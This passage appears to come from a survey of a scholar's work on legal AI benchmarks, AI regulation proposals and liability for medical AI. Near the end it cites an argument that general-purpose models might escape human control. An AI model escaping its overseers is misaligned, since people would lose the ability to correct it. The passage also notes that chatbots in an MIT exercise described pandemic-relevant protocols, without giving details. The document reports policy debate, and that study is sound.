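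Contamination is harder to assess because the companies behind the commercial models did not disclose their training data. The 2023 paper could therefore only sort its tasks by whether their data had already been online. The whole collection has now been online for more than three years, so today's high scores could reflect better legal reasoning, memorised answers or both, and the leaderboard alone doesn't show which. The 2024 chapter says that public tests now come with "expiration dates". Keeping a test secret would avoid this, but outsiders could no longer check it for errors.

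Another gap is legal research. In many tasks the prompt supplies the legal text or rule, which a lawyer would usually have to find. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), which Zheng led and Guha co-wrote, tests this skill with bar exam questions and with 6,853 yes-or-no questions on housing law, whose answers are in a pool of about two million passages. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, cite it as evidence that finding the right authority is still difficult when the answer depends on particular facts and exceptions.

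### Who should test legal AI

*There is no free benchmark* turns from how to build a test to who should run it. Guha led the research and wrote the paper with Nyarko and Ho. It appeared in July 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in a special feature that three of the paper's co-authors organised. The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It cites a 2024 article on AI regulation, which Guha also led, for its institutional approach.

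Guha and colleagues call a field legible if there are public benchmark results for the AI systems people commonly use in it. By this standard, legal AI is illegible. Westlaw, LexisNexis and Harvey all sell research tools, but the public knows little about how often these tools hallucinate (make up facts or law) or how their performance varies between areas of law. Without this information, it is hard for lawyers to meet their professional duty to understand the risks of their tools. Ho told Stanford HAI that more than 1,700 legal cases have involved hallucinated facts, cases or laws.

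LegalBench does not solve this problem. The paper counts it among tests that look narrowly at the "reasoning" of models in isolation. It also criticises CaseHOLD and the retrieval benchmark for reusing legal data in ways that don't closely resemble real legal work. The criticism is fair, since the current leaderboard covers 151 models but none of the research products from those three companies.

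The paper makes an exception for discovery software, which has a longer history of public testing. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, a 2022 article by Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, lists ways that mistakes or deliberate abuse can distort a machine-assisted search for documents, and argues that proper review can prevent much of this distortion.

#### Six choices that shape a result

Guha and colleagues break a benchmark down into six choices, each of which can change the result:

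- **Task:** a test of summarising says nothing about drafting.
- **Data:** two sets of questions for the same task can differ greatly in difficulty.
- **Procedure:** Google reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, but it had used an unusual way of prompting, and GPT-4 came out ahead under standard conditions.
- **Measurements:** a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting collapsed lungs, but only 0.77 for the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis.
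- **Systems:** Meta entered a different version of its model in a popular chatbot ranking from the one it released to the public.
- **Transparency:** publishing the questions lets others find errors, but also lets developers train on them.

The paper's main legal example concerns the data. An academic study found that an AI research tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated in 33% of its queries. The company replied that its own, previously unpublished tests showed an error rate of 10%. Because the company, unlike the study, had not disclosed its questions, outsiders couldn't tell why the numbers differed. The company may have used easier questions, or questions closer to what its customers ask. Ho and Christopher Manning, another co-author of the PNAS paper, also worked on the academic study, so they have a stake in this dispute. The paper's point holds whichever figure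 is more accurate, since a buyer can't interpret a number without knowing the test behind it.

The company Paxton AI announced that its tool had scored over 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The company had used the data on overruling sentences from the CaseHOLD paper, Guha's first legal benchmark paper. Zheng and colleagues had described this as the easiest of their three tasks, and ordinary BERT scored an F1 of 0.958 on it in 2021.

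Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that existing legal tests mostly check whether a cited source exists and is on topic, when the more important question is whether it supports the claim. For example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs might ask how long they have to appeal. An answer of 30 days could pass both checks by citing a real rule about civil appeals, but it would be wrong because another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

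They offer little evidence of their own. They wrote 18 sample answers to six prompts by hand, choosing cases in which the usual checks would miss the problem, so the exercise shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Still, the problem makes a dispute like the one over Thomson Reuters harder to settle. Two tests could use identical questions and report different hallucination rates because one counts only invented cases and the other also counts real cases that don't support the claim.

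#### Why each institution falls short

Guha told Stanford HAI that "someone has to do the benchmarking", and the paper considers who could do it. Vendors have the money and technical skill, but they want to sell their products. All six choices give them chances to make their results look better. They also may not know what a realistic test looks like, because confidentiality can prevent them from seeing how clients use their tools.

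Law firms know how they use the tools, but a firm that has found the best one would lose its advantage over rivals by publishing its test results. Firms could share the work of testing through a consortium, though the largest members would probably steer it towards their own kind of practice.

Academics are more independent and know how to run a test. They usually lack the money to test many products and often can't get access to them, since vendors sell mainly to institutions. Journals and conferences reward creating a new benchmark much more than rerunning an old one on current models. They also tend to require authors to publish their data, which exposes the test to contamination.

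Public bodies have the clearest duty to serve everyone, but bar associations and state courts have little technical expertise. A federal agency might have more but struggle with state and local law. The right answer to a question about eviction can depend on the county and the year, unlike whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, which is the same wherever the patient lives.

#### Three models for three budgets

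Guha and colleagues find no ideal institution for the job, so their choice depends on how much money is available. With ample funding, a single independent body would choose the tasks, build the tests and publish results regularly. Their model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition systems since 1994 on private data so that vendors can't train on the answers. They consider this the best arrangement, but say NIST would need new resources after recent government cuts. It would also need access to legal AI products. Face recognition companies submit their systems for testing, but the paper gives no evidence that legal vendors would do the same.

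With about a tenth of the resources, an organisation could coordinate a consortium and give each member the work it does best. Public bodies would help choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would provide money and legal expertise, and developers would give technical support. The precedent is MLPerf, a joint project of universities and companies that has measured the speed of machine learning hardware since 2018. A consortium would be somewhat less independent and open, because firms would take part only if the tests suited their work and might insist on seeing the results first.

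For a budget one-tenth that size, the paper recommends grants for narrow tests, starting with tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer. A large firm can try a product before buying it, but a tenant asking a chatbot about an eviction has no practical way to check the answer. The paper suggests bankruptcy, housing and child custody as subjects. This is the cheapest of the three plans and the closest to what Guha and his co-authors have already done, but it would leave most commercial legal products untested.

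## AI regulation and liability for medical AI

In 2023 politicians, companies and researchers were calling for new AI rules, often without explaining which harm the rules would prevent or who would enforce them. Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined the four most common proposals for the United States in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, published in the *George Washington Law Review*. Guha and Lawrence are joint first authors.

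For each proposal, they ask whether the necessary technology and agreed methods exist, and whether the government has the staff, expertise and authority to carry it out. They mostly leave aside whether Congress would pass it.

### Four regulatory tools

| Tool | What companies would have to do | Is the information public? | Does the government review it? | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
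| Disclosure | Publish information about an AI system | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Give the government information about a system | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Meet certain criteria before developing or releasing a system | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | Have an auditor check a system against rules or standards | No | Yes | No |

The categories overlap in practice. If an agency publishes its register, registration becomes a form of disclosure, and if a system can't go on sale until the government has reviewed its audit, auditing becomes a form of licensing.

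Disclosure is supposed to help the public judge AI systems and choose between them. Disclosure laws face a technical problem when they require information nobody knows how to produce. For example, researchers don't agree on how to explain a large model's individual predictions. The laws also face an institutional problem, because an agency has to know what to ask for and be able to check the answers. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies with known uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Guha and colleagues think performance figures are more useful than details of the training data, because a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know how often the system is wrong.

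**Registration** gives the government a record of which systems exist and who makes them. Some proposals would cover models above a certain size or amount of training computation. But researchers keep getting similar abilities out of smaller models, and developers can add abilities after registering by training a model further or connecting it to other software. Agencies would also struggle with the number of models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, already had more than 120,000 when the article was written. Clinical trials show how a register can fail without enforcement. Sponsors must report their results to a federal database, but almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials chose not to impose fines, which could have been thousands of dollars a day.

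**Licensing** goes further and keeps a system off the market until it meets a standard. Such standards work best when regulators know how people will use a product, which is why crash tests imitate common road accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. It also changes often, so regulators would have to decide which updates require a new licence. The government would need enough experts to grant and revoke licences and watch for violations. The closest existing example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. Although these have much narrower uses than a chatbot, the agency is still working out how to handle updates. It has explored plans that would let a manufacturer make limited changes without a new approval, but not move a device to a different group of patients.

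Auditing checks whether a system works as its developer claims and follows the rules. The main technical obstacle is the lack of agreed standards for qualities such as fairness, and the main institutional one is keeping auditors independent. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the government paid them than when the company they were auditing did. New York City ran into both obstacles with a law that requires employers to get bias audits of AI hiring tools. The city delayed enforcement twice because so many people commented or asked what the law required. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software and had released its own audit tool, had lobbied for the law. The company had also advertised a "neutral third party" audit of its software after framing the auditors' questions itself.

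### Regulatory alignment

In AI research, the alignment problem is the concern that an AI system may not advance human goals and values. Guha and colleagues apply this idea to regulation, which is aligned if its effects would match the values it is meant to serve. They describe two ways regulation can be misaligned.

The first is regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment, in which a rule doesn't achieve its purpose. Many companies test hiring software with the 80% rule, a federal guideline that treats a hiring process as suspect if a protected group's success rate is less than 80% of the majority group's. If a firm hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the firm fails. It might pass by removing any information that correlates with sex from its software. But if that includes the best predictor of job performance, the software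 becomes less accurate, and the firm meets the target without necessarily treating anyone more fairly.

The second is value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, in which serving one value harms another. An agency can't check whether a programme disadvantages a racial group without data on race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 federal agencies, 21 said data problems hindered their equity assessments.

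The article concludes that proposals to regulate AI tend to suffer from both kinds of misalignment and face many of the same practical obstacles. It also concludes that the federal government can reduce the misalignment by accounting for those obstacles when it designs the rules. The obstacles include vague scope, missing standards and a shortage of experts. In 2022, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government.

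Bioweapons are the article's main example of mismatch. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the worrying answers added to calls for restrictions on language models. Guha and colleagues found similar information on Wikipedia. They suggest that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good, since making bioweapons is already illegal and requires physical materials wherever the information comes from.

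The argument about laboratories is sound, but the comparison with Wikipedia is weak. According to the MIT paper, the chatbots also identified detailed protocols and explained how to troubleshoot them, and the article's side-by-side table has no Wikipedia equivalent. We also can't learn much from the comparison about today's far more capable models.

### The case for and against licensing

Guha and colleagues are most critical of licensing. Its supporters include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who proposed it to the US Senate in 2023. Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case that year in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They compare the most advanced models to new drugs, and argue that if a model could seriously endanger the public, its developer should have to show that it meets safety standards before releasing it widely. They add that developers may also need a licence to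 build such a model, since someone could steal or leak it before its release.

Guha and colleagues object that the cost of complying with licensing rules would favour large companies. They point to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. Established companies might also shape the rules to keep out competitors. Licensing would be hard to enforce against developers abroad, and as small models improve, a threshold based on computing power would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Licensing could also stop outside researchers from finding faults. In computer security, one open project that scans software for weaknesses has found more than 30,000 problems.

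The objection about costs is weaker if licensing covers only a handful of very expensive models, though Guha and colleagues doubt that the number would stay small. The comparison with computer security is also imperfect, because developers can usually patch faulty software but can't recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it. The disagreement depends partly on which harms one has in mind. Regulators can learn from frequent, limited harms and adjust the rules, but Anderljung and colleagues are worried about harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

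### Recommendations and later laws

The article first recommends adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell the government when an AI system causes harm or malfunctions. Reports could be voluntary or compulsory. The FDA already collects them for drugs and medical devices, as does the Federal Aviation Administration for aviation. Guha and colleagues favour this approach because regulators know much less than companies about new risks, and because setting it up requires little technical capacity. A register of models would help agencies determine whether two reports are about the same system, which they need to know.

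A reporting requirement would still have to define a reportable event. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the value of this requirement depends entirely on which events count as serious incidents. Reporting also does little to prevent a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller incidents, which is the case that supporters of licensing care about most.

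Guha and colleagues also recommend independent audits, with a body to oversee the auditors modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. That board is an imperfect model, since it expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. They also warn Congress against passing vague principles and leaving companies or agencies to resolve conflicts between those principles.

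They also recommend against creating a single AI regulator, because at least eight federal agencies already regulate AI in their own fields. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) argues the opposite, in reply to Nvidia and IBM rather than Guha. It says that separate regulators for airlines, medicine and other fields would not deal with general-purpose models that people can misuse in many fields, that improve very quickly and that might escape human control. Both arguments have merit, since an aviation regulator knows more about aircraft than a new AI agency would but has no obvious reason to examine a chatbot's knowledge of biology.

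Some later US laws combine disclosure with incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes a similar approach. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require companies to join a federal testing programme before releasing advanced models, which comes close to licensing. These measures are not evidence that the article influenced lawmakers, despite Columbia's claim about Guha's early writing on incident reporting.

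### Doctors, chatbots and malpractice

The article leaves open whether the developer of an AI system or the organisation using it should be responsible for harm the system causes. Guha has worked on this question in medicine with Michelle Mello. He told Columbia Law School that medical AI is hard for courts because its risks and benefits are both substantial. The same system could give more people access to health care and also harm patients by misdiagnosing them.

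Lawyers often advise doctors to use language models to augment their judgment, not replace it. In *ChatGPT and Physicians’ Malpractice Risk*, Mello and Guha (2023) sympathise with doctors who find this unhelpful, since no competent doctor would follow a chatbot blindly and the advice doesn't explain what legally safe use looks like. Mello and Guha conclude that doctors should use chatbots only to supplement more traditional sources of medical guidance, because the chatbots' advice was not yet accurate enough. Chatbots have improved a lot since early 2023, but even a very accurate one will sometimes be wrong, and courts will still have to decide who is liable.

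### What the court cases show

Because few courts had ruled on injuries from AI, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, also covered ordinary software. According to their policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside health care. The decisions show how judges reason about software, but not how often AI injures patients, because most injuries never lead to a court ruling.

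The medical cases fall into three groups:

- **Software that manages care or resources.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs said that a badly designed screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court upheld the claim.
- **Software that doctors consult when making decisions.** Patients may sue the developer for a faulty design, the doctor for relying on a wrong answer, or both.
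- **Software inside medical devices.** In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is an example of a doctor following a wrong recommendation. A young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects had a heart screening. The software classified the patient as "normal", the physicians accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. (Mello and Guha describe the program only as software, so it may not have used AI.)

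To win a case like this, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. The physicians clearly had a duty to their patient. The dispute was about whether they should have questioned the software's answer or reached the right one on their own, and the court let that claim go to trial. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence agreement left the final decision to the physicians and because the developer was not a health care provider under state law.

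Suing developers is difficult for other reasons. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods. Federal law can block some state claims over devices that the FDA has cleared. In most states, a plaintiff who blames a product's design must also show that a safer alternative was available, which is hard for a model whose workings nobody fully understands. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often lost because they could show that software had failed but not which defect caused the failure. The law may be changing, though. Mello told Stanford Medicine that courts had already treated self-driving software as a product.

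AI can also harm patients by failing to raise an alarm. Mello's later slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, give the example of a tool that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if it puts the risk at 25% or more. The tool misses a patient whose usual readings are abnormal because of other conditions and recent surgery, and he dies. If the tool catches more cases overall than the nurses' old method did, it is hard to say whether the hospital was careless to rely on it. The answer may depend on whether anyone told the nurse that the tool worked less well for patients like him.

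The standard for judging doctors is also changing. Courts traditionally asked what other doctors in the same specialty would have done. Mello's slides cite a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, a scholarly summary that courts can choose to adopt. Under it, doctors must provide the care that the profession regards as competent, and common practice can fall short of that. Where courts adopt it, the physicians in a case like *Sampson* could not defend themselves simply by showing that their colleagues also trusted the software.

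Juries may be more forgiving. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. They did not show similar leniency toward doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care. Participants read short scenarios, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberations.

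### Advice to hospitals

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to distinguish between AI tools by their liability risk, which depends on four factors: how likely the tool is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm they would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A program that drafts notes for a doctor to correct after an appointment would be relatively low risk. One that sets drug doses in an emergency would be much riskier, because the staff have little time to notice a mistake and the consequences could be fatal. They recommend that hospitals watch the riskier tools more closely or not buy them.

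Hospitals have bargaining power because many developers are competing for their business and for access to patient data. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals use it to negotiate contracts that make developers share information about how they tested a tool, carry enough insurance and pay for errors in its output. The hospital would pay for harm caused by using the tool badly. In her slides, Mello adds that hospitals should record what a tool recommended, which version they were using and why the clinician accepted or rejected the advice.

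This advice is practical for hospitals but does less for patients, because a contract can settle which company pays a successful claim without making the claim easier to win. In the brief, Mello and Guha suggest that policymakers require developers to disclose how they train their models, and consider guidelines on telling patients when doctors use AI. They also don't want fear of lawsuits to keep useful tools out of hospitals. Older decision software has prevented injuries, and they note that failing to adopt a new tool could itself one day be considered harmful.

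### Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation

Guha's own working paper, *Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation*, does not appear to be public, even as an abstract. Its title suggests it covers rules for particular uses of AI, such as diagnosis or hiring. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists the companies that deploy such applications separately from those that develop the underlying models. The 2024 article gives some reasons to focus on applications, mainly that regulators can set better standards when they know what a system is for. But Guha wrote that article with coauthors and may take a different view in the working paper.
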